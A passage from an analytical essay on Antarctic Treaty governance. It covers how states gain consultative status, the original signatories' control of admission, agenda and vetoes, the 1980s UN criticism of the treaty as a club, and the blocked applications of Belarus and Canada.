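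Databases also favour some countries. Scopus covers journals from North America and Europe better than those from Africa and parts of Asia, and it covers law, politics and history poorly. Ranking the journals makes this worse. Only 14% of Russia's Antarctic papers appeared in the top quarter of journals, against about 65% for the United States, Britain, Australia and Germany. Larson and colleagues point out that journals in languages other than English tend to have lower impact scores, so some of that gap may reflect where scientists choose to publish. Brazil, India and the Czech Republic, whose votes depend on their research, also had low shares.

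Deciding which papers count as Antarctic is difficult. Larson and colleagues asked three experts to rate 300 randomly chosen results from their search. On average, the experts judged Antarctica to be the main subject of 49% and a partial subject of another 27%, while 21% mentioned the region but were about something else. The search's reported precision of 97% counts those passing mentions as relevant. *Identifying and benchmarking polar research* (Gray and Ager, 2025) examines the same difficulty with keyword searches. An applicant listing its own work has good reason to count generously. Belarus cited 142 "articles or abstracts" covering 2007 to 2022, according to Research Professional News' *Belarussian anger after Ukraine says supporting Russian invasion is incompatible*. A conference abstract takes much less work than a journal article, so that total is not comparable with the Czech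 Republic's 153 papers.

A target for papers might also lead scientists to publish more papers that are less useful. Before 2021 other scientists cited Antarctic research more than the world average for comparable work, and since then they have cited it less. Umeå University's *Antarctic research enters a new phase as global effort evolves* (2026) suggests that rapid growth of output in some countries and changes in who works with whom may have contributed, but the causes are not yet clear. Nobody has shown that the wish for a vote contributed to the decline.

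Giving weight to stations also has some merit. They are expensive, so a government that funds one every year shows a commitment that is harder to fake than a list of publications. If only papers counted, a state could qualify without sending anyone south, although the treaty asks for research in Antarctica. Countries without stations often depend on those that have them, as the Netherlands does on Britain, so some states would still have to run bases even if every applicant took the Dutch route.

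Gray and Hughes answer that many stations have spare capacity, so more countries could work in Antarctica without anyone building new ones. Sharing is probably the best use of existing stations, but it gives the host some political leverage. A state that works from a Consultative Party's station needs that government's goodwill both to do its research and to gain a vote.

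## Did the original twelve keep control?

Consultative Parties decide together who joins them, and each can put proposals on the agenda or block them. The original twelve have kept more control over some of these powers than others. They have shared control of admission since 1977, but nine of them still dominated the agenda in the 1990s and 2000s. The twelve have never had more power to block proposals than the states they admitted.

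### Admission

The twelve were the only Consultative Parties for the treaty's first sixteen years. According to Dudeney and Walton (2012), in *Leadership in politics and science within the Antarctic Treaty*, other countries had little incentive to seek a vote until talks on mining and the prospect of a treaty review gave them a reason.

Poland's admission ended the original twelve's monopoly on consultative status. Admitted states outnumbered the originals 14 to 12 by November 1990 and now outnumber them 17 to 12. They have also used their power to block other applicants. Ukraine, admitted in 2004, has blocked Belarus, and China, admitted in 1985, has joined Russia in blocking Canada, as the South African news site Daily Maverick (2026) reported.

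Any of the twelve could have stopped any of these admissions, so they gave up their monopoly voluntarily, one applicant at a time. Each of them can still keep an applicant out, but so can later members such as Ukraine and China.

### The agenda

Proposals usually reach a Consultative Meeting as working papers, which the delegates must discuss. Gardiner, Gilbert and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring the performance of Antarctic Treaty decision‐making* that only Consultative Parties and official observers such as SCAR may submit working papers. Non-Consultative Parties can submit only information papers, which the meeting need not discuss.

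Dudeney and Walton measured a state's leadership by the number of working papers it submitted from 1992 to 2010. Each paper was worth one point. Two states that wrote a paper together got half a point each. If there were more than two, the first-named state got half a point and the others divided the rest equally. On a paper by Australia, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom, Australia would get half a point and the other three a sixth each.

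Papers usually list their authors alphabetically, so crediting each paper to its first-listed author favoured Argentina and Australia over Britain and the United States. Dudeney and Walton thought the bias was small, and Britain ranked first despite it.

The table shows how the points were distributed. Dudeney and Walton give the figures for the top three (42%), all seven claimants (65%), the top ten (82%) and the 14 least active. The other rows were calculated by subtraction.

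| Authors of working papers, 1992–2010 | Share |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom, New Zealand, Australia | 42% |
| The other four claimants: Argentina, Chile, France, Norway | 23% |
| United States, Russia and SCAR | 17% |
| Belgium, Germany, India, Italy, the Netherlands and two other observer bodies | about 11% |
| The 14 least active Consultative Parties | under 7% |

On average, each claimant wrote about 9% of the papers, and each member of the bottom group wrote less than 0.5%. Twelve of the 14 states in that group were admitted states, including China, Brazil, South Korea and Poland. The other two, Japan and South Africa, were original signatories.

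It is more accurate to say that nine of the twelve led the agenda, namely the seven claimants, the United States and Russia. The United States hosted the 1959 conference, and the State Department had then called the signatures of the other eight "essential". It had thought the participation of Belgium, Japan and South Africa only useful, and those three did not become leaders once they had permanent seats.

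The rules do not reserve this lead for anyone. Every Consultative Party has the same right to submit working papers, so the admitted states could seek a larger share of the agenda by writing more of them. Hosting of the meetings also rotates among all 29 parties in alphabetical order, according to ASOC (2022), a coalition of environmental groups. China hosted for the first time in 2017.

They may have written so few because they did less science and so had less to propose. Dudeney and Walton compared each state's working papers with its peer-reviewed Antarctic publications over the same years, and found that states with more publications generally submitted more working papers. They called this "reassuring", but warned that the match was rough and hardly surprising among countries of such different size and wealth. Large, rich countries tend to produce more of both.

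To allow for differences in economic size, Dudeney and Walton divided both counts by each country's gross domestic product. The correlation survived, but that is weak evidence, because dividing two unrelated quantities by the same number can make them correlate. The change in the ranking is more informative. New Zealand, which benefits from American logistics, came out well ahead, followed by Chile, Argentina, Australia, the United Kingdom and Norway. All six claim territory in Antarctica. The United States dropped a long way down and China came last, although Dudeney and Walton cautioned that China's economy and research had both grown very quickly during the period. Territorial claims seem to give governments a reason to spend more on Antarctic research and diplomacy than the size of their economies would predict.

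Paper counts have limits as a measure of control. Dudeney and Walton did not look at what the papers proposed, so a minor correction to a management plan counted as much as a plan for a new treaty. They also could not count states' efforts to amend or block one another's proposals. Gardiner and colleagues add that the parties sometimes adopt rules that no working paper proposed, and that a proposal may need several papers over several years. Walton worked for the British Antarctic Survey, and the study had a grant from the Commissioner for British Antarctic Territory, so bias is possible in a ranking that puts Britain first. But most of the underlying papers are public, and other researchers have reached similar conclusions.

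Sánchez (2016), who studied participation from 1998 to 2011, also found that some original signatories had the greatest political influence, though certain later members were becoming more consistent. His period overlaps heavily with Dudeney and Walton's, so his finding is only partly independent support. *The originals* (2017), a handbook chapter on the founding states, credits most of them with much of the "heavy lifting" on wildlife, fishing, minerals and tourism, and with key roles in the working groups.

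Submitting a working paper does tend to get results. van Elteren (2026), in *Decisions at the end of the world*, matched 6,368 meeting papers with the 793 numbered instruments that the parties adopted between 1961 and 2025. ("Instrument" here covers every kind of adopted text, binding or not.) For the 1,595 working papers submitted since 1991, he also classified what happened at the meeting:

- The parties adopted a numbered instrument in response to 522 papers (33%).
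- They agreed to or endorsed another 425 (27%) without adopting one.
- They referred or deferred 286 (18%) and merely noted 193 (12%).
- They recorded a collective failure to agree on 41 (2.6%).

The remaining papers had unclear outcomes, were withdrawn, or did not appear in the reports. Language models did most of the reading, and van Elteren says that no independent human check has measured their accuracy, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off. He does not break the outcomes down by the state that submitted the paper, so it is unclear whether the originals' proposals succeed more often than other states' or are just more numerous.

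The counts by state stop in 2010 and 2011. Since then, China has overtaken the United States as the largest producer of Antarctic publications, according to *Antarctic science operations must account for climate change and extreme environmental events*, a 2026 paper. If proposals follow research, China's share of the agenda should be growing too. There is a hint of this in the separate commission that manages Southern Ocean fisheries, where China appears to have proposed a marine reserve after a decade of blocking them alongside Russia, as Walters (2026) reported in October in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*. The nine probably still write more than their share of working papers, but their lead may be smaller than it was in 2010.

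### The power to block

Under consensus, an objection from a state admitted in 2014 counts exactly as much as one from a state that signed in 1959.

For example, many governments tried in Berlin in 2022 to list the emperor penguin as a Specially Protected Species under the Environmental Protocol, which would have restricted shipping and tourism around it. The penguin breeds on sea ice, which is breaking up earlier in the year as the climate warms. The German hosts said that an "overwhelming majority" thought the evidence sufficient but that "one party" had blocked the decision. Officials identified that party as China, according to The Hindu's *China blocks moves to step up protection of emperor penguins*.

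The case for listing was stronger by the time the parties met in Hiroshima in May 2026. The International Union for Conservation of Nature had declared the penguin endangered the month before. SCAR, which had refused for decades to judge applicants' science, had assessed the penguin's risk of extinction and agreed with that classification. According to the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, supporters also pointed out that SCAR had followed guidelines adopted by the treaty's own environmental committee.

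China still objected. It accepted that the penguin was at risk and deserved priority, but called the listing "premature" and wanted the parties to look for alternatives. According to GMA News' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins*, the chair, Hideki Uyama, told reporters that China had "strongly opposed" the proposal and that Russia had sided with China. The parties settled for using existing tools, encouraging more monitoring and telling the rest of the world about threats from outside the region.

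Russia is an original signatory and China is not, but that made no difference to the outcome. China alone had blocked the listing in 2022. The scientific evidence and nearly all the governments supported the listing, but the rules provided no way to overrule a single objector.

However, an objection that blocks a rule doesn't necessarily stop the work behind it. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the governments that want to protect the penguin can still share information, compile evidence and design protected areas without consensus. The Hiroshima meeting also approved two new protected areas and revised the plans for thirteen others. Van Elteren suggests that dividing the rules into separate subjects may help cooperation survive disagreements like this one, although he says his data cannot prove it.

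A government can also hold up a binding measure without objecting to it, by never approving it at home. Only measures on protected areas and historic sites are exempt, because they are approved automatically after 90 days. Gardiner and colleagues found that a 1989 recommendation on environmental monitoring took 30 years to come into force. Measures on tourism from 2004 and 2009 and on liability for environmental damage from 2005 had still not come into force when the paper was written. The original twelve use this power too. France and Australia ended the 1988 minerals convention by refusing to ratify it.

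In 2002 Britain, which has written the most working papers, proposed automatic approval for all measures but could not get a consensus. A state can therefore lead the agenda for decades without being able to change a procedure that slows down its own proposals.

The 41 working papers that ended in recorded disagreement may understate how often members block proposals, and van Elteren warns against reading the figure as a veto rate. The reports often leave out objections and bargaining. They also omit proposals that governments never tabled because they expected another government to object. The penguin case is on record only because its supporters kept pursuing it.

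The effect is clearer from the content of the binding rules, which has narrowed. Gardiner and colleagues studied the 725 instruments that the ordinary Consultative Meetings adopted from 1961 to 2022, using the 44 subject categories in the treaty secretariat's database. For each group of documents they calculated the probability that two chosen at random would cover different subjects. This stayed high for working papers, so governments were still raising a wide range of issues, but it fell towards zero for binding measures. Since 2009 every binding measure has concerned a protected area, a managed area or a historic site. Of the 240 measures adopted between 1995 and 2022, only six dealt with anything else, and three of those were not in force. The parties have handled other subjects through resolutions, which are voluntary.

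Voluntary rules can lead to binding ones, but van Elteren found little sign of this in Antarctica. In the links he traced between instruments, no voluntary resolution became a binding measure. Much of the parties' joint work is now maintaining existing instruments. He found that two-thirds of the instruments adopted since 2005 amend, replace or retire an earlier one, compared with a tenth before 1995.

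Gardiner and colleagues name the growth and diversity of the membership as one likely cause of the shift to voluntary rules, along with the consensus requirement and the difficulty of the issues. They did not test any of these explanations. Membership growth fits the timing poorly, because most of the admissions came before 1991. Twenty-six Consultative Parties still agreed on the Environmental Protocol that year, and the Consultative Parties adopted occasional binding measures on other subjects until 2009. Only the Czech Republic has joined them since then. The number of vetoes probably matters less than how far apart the governments holding them have moved. In 2022, for the first time, they could not agree on the final report of their meeting, because of a dispute over statements about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

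A veto is most useful to a government that likes the existing rules, and the twelve wrote the most basic of these by themselves. They adopted the freeze on claims, the permanent seats, the admission procedure and every recommendation of the first eight meetings before any other state had a vote. No later member can undo the freeze or take away a permanent seat unless all twelve agree. But even together, the twelve cannot add a binding rule if any of the other seventeen objects.

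## Why did critics call the treaty a club, and how did its members respond?

A state without consultative status cannot block decisions under the treaty, even if it has joined. In the 1980s several such states complained to the United Nations. Malaysia, the most persistent of them, called the arrangement a "gentleman's club" and a relic of colonialism. The members defended the treaty at the UN, and over the same years they admitted more states and gave up their plans for mining. Critics have since added an argument based on sea-level rise.

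### Mining rules behind closed doors

By the early 1980s the Consultative Parties were negotiating rules for mining in Antarctica, with a moratorium in place until they finished. The freeze on claims in Article IV had worked while nobody was earning money from the continent's minerals, but a mining company would want to know which government could license it, which could tax it and which would keep rivals off its site. Claimant states and states that recognised no claims would give it different answers.

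Nobody knew how much oil, gas and metal Antarctica held. Zainal Abidin, a Malaysian delegate, cited an estimate of 45 billion barrels of oil and 115 trillion cubic feet of gas under the continental shelf of West Antarctica, according to the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting* (1983). He conceded that the size and quality of the metal deposits were unknown. He asked why the Consultative Parties were negotiating so seriously and in secret when they were telling outsiders that mining would not be practical or profitable until the next century.

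Chile's delegate, Zegers, reasonably answered that the early stage of the work made it possible to put the environment first and to anticipate interests that might arise later. His answer explains the timing of the work, but not why it was done in private.

### The question of Antarctica at the UN

Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, urged the General Assembly to take up Antarctica on 29 September 1982. The following March the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states outside the Cold War alliances, met in New Delhi and called for a comprehensive UN study. They wanted Antarctica to stay peaceful and be accessible to all nations, and any use of its resources to benefit all mankind. On 11 August 1983, Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda asked the Assembly to add Antarctica to its agenda and attached the movement's text to their letter (Jacobs and Omardin, 1983, *Request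 for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda*).

The Consultative Parties moved quickly, adopting a joint position paper on 19 August. India acceded to the treaty the same day and applied for a vote, and on 12 September the Parties accepted both India and Brazil, which raised their number from 14 to 16. When the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security, opened its debate on 28 November, Jacobs told it that 14 nations could no longer expect to manage a tenth of the earth's surface without accountability.

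Jacobs, who represented Antigua and Barbuda, said his small Caribbean country cared about Antarctica because damage there could affect everyone. The continent's ice reflects most of the sunlight that reaches it and strongly influences the world's climate. Yet the Consultative Parties had held all their meetings in secret. Jacobs asked for a study of ways to "broaden the base of decision-making" without abandoning the treaty.

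Zainal Abidin went further, saying that the treaty's two tiers of membership made acceding states promise to obey rules they had no role in making. Most states, he said, would find this "accession without representation" very hard to accept. The research needed for a vote was beyond their means, so they were effectively excluded. Auburn had made the same point in 1982 about the "high entry fee". Zainal Abidin also accused the members of refusing to cooperate with UN bodies such as the Food and Agriculture Organization, and of keeping information even from the treaty's other parties. The members did not let SCAR, the scientific committee, attend their meetings even as an observer.

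The members later met this last complaint by letting SCAR submit working papers, which, oddly, 29 governments that have joined the treaty cannot do.

Australia's delegate, Woolcott, replied for the Consultative Parties. He said the treaty was open to every country, kept weapons out of Antarctica, provided for inspections and encouraged shared research. He argued that replacing it could lead to an arms race and new territorial claims, and that it was unrealistic to expect governments to agree on anything better given the state of world affairs.

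This partly answered a proposal Jacobs had not made, since Antigua and Barbuda had asked for a study. But Zainal Abidin had ended by calling for the UN to explore a representative regime "beyond the Antarctic Treaty", so the members had some grounds for suspicion.

The UN General Assembly's *Draft resolution* (1983) lists eight sponsors of the request for a study: Antigua and Barbuda, Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Thailand. The Assembly adopted its resolution, *Question of Antarctica* (1983), without a vote on 15 December. The first part of the UN Secretary-General's *Study requested under General Assembly resolution 38/77* (1984) followed on 31 October 1984.

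The Assembly debated Antarctica every year after that, and the 1983 agreement did not last. Pannatier records that the Assembly passed several resolutions even though some Antarctic states refused to take part in the vote. In the Assembly's *Question of Antarctica* (1988), the majority declared that all members of the international community should take part in negotiating any minerals regime, and asked the Consultative Parties to invite the Secretary-General to all their meetings. By then the Consultative Parties had concluded their minerals convention, and the Assembly could embarrass them but had no power over the treaty.

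### The common heritage of mankind

Malaysia's alternative was to treat Antarctica as the common heritage of mankind. Under this principle, no state may own an area. States manage it together, use it only peacefully, share the benefits and preserve it for future generations. Pardo, Malta's ambassador, had pioneered the idea, which the General Assembly applied to the deep seabed in 1970 and the Moon Agreement extended to the Moon in 1979. In Antarctica, it would have ended national claims and created a decision-making body that represented all states.

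Zegers replied that the seabed and outer space had been legal voids, whereas Antarctica already had a treaty, a long history of human activity and claims of sovereignty, including Chile's. At a later meeting, another delegate called comparing Antarctica with them a "legal aberration", according to the UN General Assembly's record. Chile did not oppose common heritage everywhere, since it had ratified the Moon Agreement, as Jacobs had mentioned.

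The reply was weaker than it sounded, because the critics were disputing the right of a few governments to create that legal regime. Another Malaysian diplomat, Zain-Azraai, pointed out in *Antarctica* (1987) that no state outside the seven claimants recognised their territorial claims. In practice, though, a universal regime would have needed the claimants' cooperation, and since the 1950s they had refused to let the continent become international territory.

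The critics' aims were also hard to combine. Common heritage includes a share of the proceeds, and the New Delhi text assumed that somebody would exploit Antarctica's resources. Yet Zainal Abidin also cited environmentalists who wanted Antarctica to become a world park, which presumably would have no mining proceeds to share.

### South Africa's permanent seat

Jacobs also demanded that the Consultative Parties expel South Africa, whose government enforced apartheid. Other international bodies had shunned the country, and it could no longer take part in UN debates, but it held a permanent seat among the Consultative Parties as an original signatory. Jacobs accused the Soviet Union of hypocrisy for condemning South Africa while working with it in Antarctica.

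South Africa kept its seat throughout apartheid and still has it. As a Consultative Party, it could have blocked its own expulsion. The activity test would not have provided grounds to remove it, even if the test had applied to the original twelve, because it concerns only research.

Zegers's account of the treaty's success may explain why the members left South Africa alone. He said that countries without diplomatic relations had worked together in Antarctica, and that countries that had fought each other elsewhere had sat at the same table. He was probably thinking of Argentina and Britain, which had gone to war over the Falkland Islands the year before. If members had started expelling one another for what they did outside Antarctica, it would have been hard to decide where to stop.

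That is a serious argument, but accepting it gave a veto over rules for a tenth of the planet to a government most of the world had condemned. Members have since become more willing to consider a state's conduct elsewhere, as they did when Belarus applied, but they can do so only with applicants.

### Expertise against interest

Zain-Azraai's chapter centers on the contrast between claims of "expertise" and claims of "interest". He accepted that the treaty's parties were anxious not to endanger what it had achieved, but he thought Antarctica was too important to the world's security, economy, environment and weather to be a matter for them alone.

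In the same chapter, which Pannatier quotes, he charged that the system was "exclusive", "total" and "unaccountable". The Consultative Parties alone made decisions, they claimed the right to regulate every activity in Antarctica, and no other body could review or even discuss their decisions. The combination makes the charge strong, because many international bodies reserve decisions for a few members, but they usually have a narrow remit or answer to somebody else.

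Caflisch, writing in 1992 from the perspective of the Non-Consultative Parties, objected to tying the vote to research. He granted that the distinction between parties might have been justified when Antarctic activity was mainly scientific. But the Consultative Parties had since moved on to protecting the environment, and he asked why some states should be "more equal than others" in that work. The question is a good one because a state that runs a large research programme knows how research works in Antarctica, but its stations also cause some of the damage that environmental rules have to prevent.

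Pannatier considered most of the criticism unjustified and gave several reasons:

- Any UN member could join, and the 41 parties of the early 1990s represented a great majority of the world's population.
- Treaties often give their parties different rights. The French lawyer René-Jean Dupuy had written in 1960 that a hierarchy based on the amount of research was typical of treaties on technical matters.
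- Science was still the main activity in Antarctica, so the states making decisions should have direct knowledge of the place.
- The Consultative Parties had kept Antarctica stable for more than thirty years.

Open accession lets countries join the treaty and be bound by its rules, but it does not answer the complaint about who makes those rules. *Antarctica Should Remain Off Limits to United Nations Meddling*, a 1980s defence of the treaty from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, went further and claimed that any member state with a demonstrated scientific interest could become a voting party. It left out the fact that the existing voting parties could refuse.

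Dupuy's comparison with technical treaties does not answer Caflisch's objection that the treaty was no longer a technical treaty. The argument from knowledge is better, but it supports only the activity test and not the permanent seats. Experts can also advise without a vote, as SCAR does. A stronger argument for the activity test would be that the states with stations and ships have to carry out the rules, and might ignore rules imposed by a majority with nothing at stake. That would justify giving active states a vote, but it would not justify excluding everyone else.

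The record of peace is the members' best argument. Antarctica had been a likely place for conflict in the 1940s, and it stayed demilitarised through the Cold War. The claimant states would not have signed without a veto, so the treaty probably required some inequality. But the number of members with a veto had more than doubled by 1990 without any threat to the peace, so it is doubtful that peace depended on keeping other states out.

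Still, the critics had no easy way to open decision-making to more countries. If every party had a vote under the existing rules, any of 58 governments could block a measure, and the parties might never agree on anything difficult. A universal system would need majority voting, which the claimants had rejected since 1948.

### What the members gave up

Of the three main concessions, the admission of Brazil and India did most to change who decides. Pannatier, citing the historian Peter Beck, sees it as the members' response to complaints about their privileges. India was an obvious state to win over because it had tried to bring Antarctica before the UN in 1956 and 1958 and had hosted the Non-Aligned summit that called for the study. Neither country had a station, so the members had to relax their usual expectation of one.

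The decision gave two of the largest developing countries a veto and deprived Malaysia of two natural allies. When the UN debate opened, Woolcott was already speaking for a group that included them. By November 1990 the members had admitted ten more states that still have a vote, among them China, Uruguay, Peru, South Korea and Ecuador. After that it was harder to call the treaty a club for rich countries or for the countries that signed it in 1959. Outsiders now had a better chance of admission, but the existing members still decided whom to admit.

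The Consultative Parties made a much smaller change by inviting the Non-Consultative Parties to their meetings for the first time in 1983. In 1985 they extended the invitation to all future regular meetings and the preparatory meetings before them. Pannatier attributes this to the growing number of Non-Consultative Parties and their wish to be more closely involved in the work. Given the timing, UN pressure probably helped too. The invitation partly answered the complaint about secrecy, since joining the treaty now let a government hear the discussion, though not vote.

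The change with the greatest practical effect concerned mining. On 2 June 1988, the Consultative Parties concluded the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities (CRAMRA) in Wellington, which gave the seven claimants special privileges. Nineteen states signed it, but none ratified it, and it had no chance of entering into force once France and Australia refused to join. The parties then negotiated the Environmental Protocol and signed it in Madrid on 4 October 1991.

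Article 7 of the Protocol bans all mineral activity except scientific research. Until 2048, only a unanimous decision of the Consultative Parties can change the Protocol, according to *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, an explanation from YPASM, a Malaysian foundation for Antarctic research. Even after that, nobody can lift the ban without a binding legal regime for mining.

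Critics had feared that a few governments would divide the minerals among themselves, and the Protocol stopped that. But it was two original signatories, both claimants, and not the states at the UN, that defeated the convention. They used the veto that the critics objected to. The sources do not establish how much the UN debate influenced them. The Protocol also left decisions with the same group of governments.

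### How the campaign faded

In 1994 Pannatier described a "slowly dying debate" at the UN. Several of the things that had kept it going were disappearing. India, Brazil and China had joined the treaty's decision-makers, the Protocol had ruled out mining for the foreseeable future, and apartheid was ending. No one has shown how much each change mattered. The UN was still reporting on Antarctica in 2005.

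By then Malaysia had moved from challenging the treaty's members to working with them, a shift that Tepper and Haward (2005) trace from 1982 to 2004 in *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica*. The members had invited Malaysia to take part in research, and its government paid for a programme that began in 1999 with New Zealand's help. Mahathir, who had started the campaign, eventually recommended that Malaysia join the treaty.

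Malaysia's cabinet announced on 25 August 2011 that the country would join the treaty and aim to become a Consultative Party later, according to *Growing membership*, an article in the US Antarctic programme's newspaper, The Antarctic Sun. The treaty record *1959 Antarctic Treaty*, from the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, dates Malaysia's accession to 31 October 2011, 29 years after Mahathir's speech. Malaysia had accepted the accession without representation that it once condemned, and it still has no vote. The same record, updated in May 2025, shows no accession by the Philippines, Singapore or Thailand, which sponsored the 1983 resolution with Malaysia.

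Malaysia's change of mind does not settle whether the critics were right, because a government that wants influence in Antarctica has to meet the members' condition, whatever it thinks of that condition. Malaysia could also afford a research programme, which some of the other complaining states could not.

### The states that the ice could flood

Zainal Abidin warned in 1983 that the oceans would rise by about 200 feet if Antarctica's ice melted or slid into the sea. This was then a remote possibility that added weight to a dispute about minerals, but it has since become the centre of the criticism. The Australian Antarctic Program told the UN climate talks that even a small, brief overshoot of 1.5°C of warming makes the collapse of parts of the ice sheet more likely. It said the collapse would raise sea levels by several metres, which is more than the average elevation of some Pacific island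 nations and of cities such as Bangkok and Shanghai.

Polarjournal's *Countries threatened by sea-level rise call for help at Antarctic Treaty meeting* (2023) reported that representatives of low-lying and island countries, and of states outside the treaty such as Mexico, travelled to the 2023 Consultative Meeting in Helsinki to ask for immediate action. They could make their case but had no part in the decisions.

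Muhammad Irfan Sadik, who runs a coastal research organisation in Bangladesh, proposes bringing Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Tuvalu, the Maldives and Bangladesh into the core consultative framework beside the seven claimants, with Argentina and Chile as regional conveners. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Frozen Continent and the Drowning Global South*, he also calls for a formal link with the UN climate convention that would oblige the Consultative Parties to set emission targets that protect the ice sheets.

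Sadik is wrong that the treaty system has no legal ban on mining, and his picture of rich northern countries running Antarctica as they please overlooks China, India and Brazil. But his main argument does not depend on either point. The five countries could lose land, in some cases most of their territory, because of changes in a place where they have no say, and a research record is a poor measure of that interest.

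A seat might give the threatened states less than he hopes. Governments that oppose special protection for the emperor penguin argue that the treaty system has no mandate to deal with global climate change, according to the Lowy Institute. Most of the warming comes from emissions outside Antarctica, and the largest emitters seem unlikely to accept binding targets in a forum where each has a veto. Members could more easily offer the threatened states a say in which research gets priority and how quickly the findings reach coastal planners. At Hiroshima in 2026, the parties agreed to continue scientific cooperation on the effects of climate change in Antarctica, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

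Deciding which states are affected enough to qualify would also be hard. If the threat of rising seas earned a state a vote, most coastal countries could claim one, including some that already have one. The activity test has many faults, but it produces a short list of voting states.

Others have revived parts of the 1980s case. The New Zealand Centre for Global Studies' *Fit for Purpose* (2022) criticised treaty parties that reject the UN Secretary-General's description of Antarctica as part of the global commons. The scholar Alan Hemmings told The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, that governments need to make Antarctic governance friendlier to states that joined after the founding twelve. He worried that low participation could make negotiations ineffective. A contributor to the Lowy Institute's *Antarctica, explained* wrote in 2026 that the system rests on Cold War compromises and colonial-era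 assumptions, a complaint similar to Malaysia's four decades earlier.

The old complaint about secrecy has had more success. Daily Maverick's *The Ice Curtain* (2025) accused the 29 deciding governments of ignoring their own transparency rule since 1961, and credited the Netherlands with challenging the practice. *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (Walters, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the parties published the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting in record time after a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea. The Netherlands and South Korea were admitted to the deciding group later, so widening it seems to have helped here, although publishing minutes sooner does not give anyone else a vote.

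### A voice for the continent itself

The most radical recent proposal would give Antarctica itself a say. The Antarctic Alliance, a coalition of civil-society groups, scientists, lawyers and indigenous leaders launched on 1 December 2025, put a draft declaration online and revised it after comments (Antarctic Alliance, *Antarctic Declaration Draft Commentary*, 2026). Supporters signed the declaration at a festival in Cape Town on 1 December 2026, the treaty's anniversary (Human, *Festival marks Antarctica Day*, 2026).

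The June 2026 draft of the Antarctic Alliance's *Antarctica Declaration* declares Antarctica a legal person equal in law to a state, with jurisdiction over the people within it. Its land, water, ice and wildlife have their own rights, which prevail over any conflicting treaty. Governments would have to ensure that Antarctica is effectively represented in decisions that may significantly affect it. The drafters expected this to require changes to the treaty system.

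One weakness in the case for affected states is that they may want fish or, one day, minerals as well as protection for the ice. The proposal avoids this problem, but Antarctica cannot choose or dismiss its representatives. The draft calls for people with the necessary understanding, expertise and commitment, and the Alliance envisaged setting up processes to appoint them. Zain-Azraai's complaint about self-selected experts who answer to nobody would apply to these representatives too, unless somebody else could review their appointment.

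The declaration does not bind any government. Cormac Cullinan, an environmental lawyer speaking for the campaign, told Human that the alliance would next build relationships with the states most directly affected. None of the five countries on Sadik's list has a vote, so the alliance would still need a sponsor among the Consultative Parties.

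## Why has no state gained consultative status since 2014?

The Czech Republic gained consultative status in April 2014, and no state has gained it since. For several years hardly any state applied. In February 2022, while applications from Belarus and Canada were pending, Russia invaded Ukraine, another Consultative Party. Since then many members have opposed Belarus because it supports the war, and Russia and China have blocked Canada, with its science as the official reason. The applications from Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all failed in Hiroshima in May 2026.

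### The last admission and the next refusal

The Consultative Parties accepted the Czech Republic at their Brussels meeting on 29 May 2013, but its status took effect only on 1 April 2014, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Antarctica Day*. Previously, a new member could vote from the day of the decision. Because the Czech decision dates from 2013, the Parties have not agreed on a newcomer for more than thirteen years.

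The Czech application was conventional. At the 2019 Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting in Prague, the Czech foreign minister credited the Mendel station on James Ross Island, off the Antarctic Peninsula, with helping his country pass the activity test, and thanked other states for logistical support.

Venezuela applied at the 2016 meeting in Santiago with a portfolio of its past research. Some members supported the application, but the meeting declined it and recommended further work before a new one, according to *Achieving Consultative Party Status*. The members had treated Ecuador and the Netherlands in much the same way in 1989, and both gained consultative status within thirteen months. Venezuela still has no vote and was not among the applicants in Hiroshima ten years later. Its case led the members to write the 2017 guidelines on evidence, which every later applicant has had to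 follow.

### Belarus

Belarus joined the treaty in 2006 and applied for a vote in 2019. The pandemic delayed the first discussion of its request, as Ferrada explains. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Final Report of the Forty-fifth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023), by the 2023 meeting in Helsinki Belarus had run 15 seasonal expeditions involving more than 90 of its scientists and had a station near Vechernyaya Mount in East Antarctica. It shared transport and logistics with Russia.

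The United States, as depositary, confirmed in Helsinki that Belarus had complied with the 2017 guidelines, and it confirmed the same for Canada. Neither state gained a vote, so complying with the guidelines does little more than get an application considered.

At the opening of the Helsinki meeting, Finland's deputy foreign minister called Russia's invasion of Ukraine illegal, and Russia complained that she was politicising the meeting. Ukraine reported that a ballistic missile had hit the head office of its Antarctic programme and that many of its scientists were away fighting. Some parties condemned Belarus for supporting Russia. But the passage on Belarus's application records only the objection, from some parties, that Belarus had not done substantial research.

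A year later, in Kochi, the members put the political objection on record. According to the adopted text, which Shibata quotes, many parties did not think agreement was possible under "current political circumstances". Others held that Belarus had not passed the activity test, and were concerned about the quality of its science and the narrowness of its programme. Ferrada considers this a turning point because the official record had never before shown the geopolitical context of a refusal.

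The final report does not name the objectors. Kobe University's field report from the meeting, *46 ATCM現地調査報告* (2024), attributes the political reason to Western European states. According to the magazine Diplomatic Courier, Ukraine's National Antarctic Scientific Center said that Ukraine and 17 other parties had rejected Belarus's application. The centre's head cited Belarus's support for Russia's aggression, which has no connection with Antarctica, and its work with scientific institutions in occupied Crimea, which included Antarctic research.

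A refusal on political grounds is hard to square with Article IX(2), which mentions only research. Shibata describes the legal arguments that Ukraine and some European members put forward. In 2023 Ukraine argued that every party to the treaty must comply with the UN Charter. The 2024 version was more elaborate:

1. The treaty's preamble refers to the Charter, so the treaty incorporates the Charter's ban on the use of force.
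2. A state that breaks the ban anywhere, even far from Antarctica, threatens the peaceful use of Antarctica.
3. Article X obliges the parties to make efforts to prevent activity in Antarctica that is contrary to the treaty's principles.
4. The members have cited Article X as their authority for examining applicants since 1977, so they may refuse an applicant on this ground.

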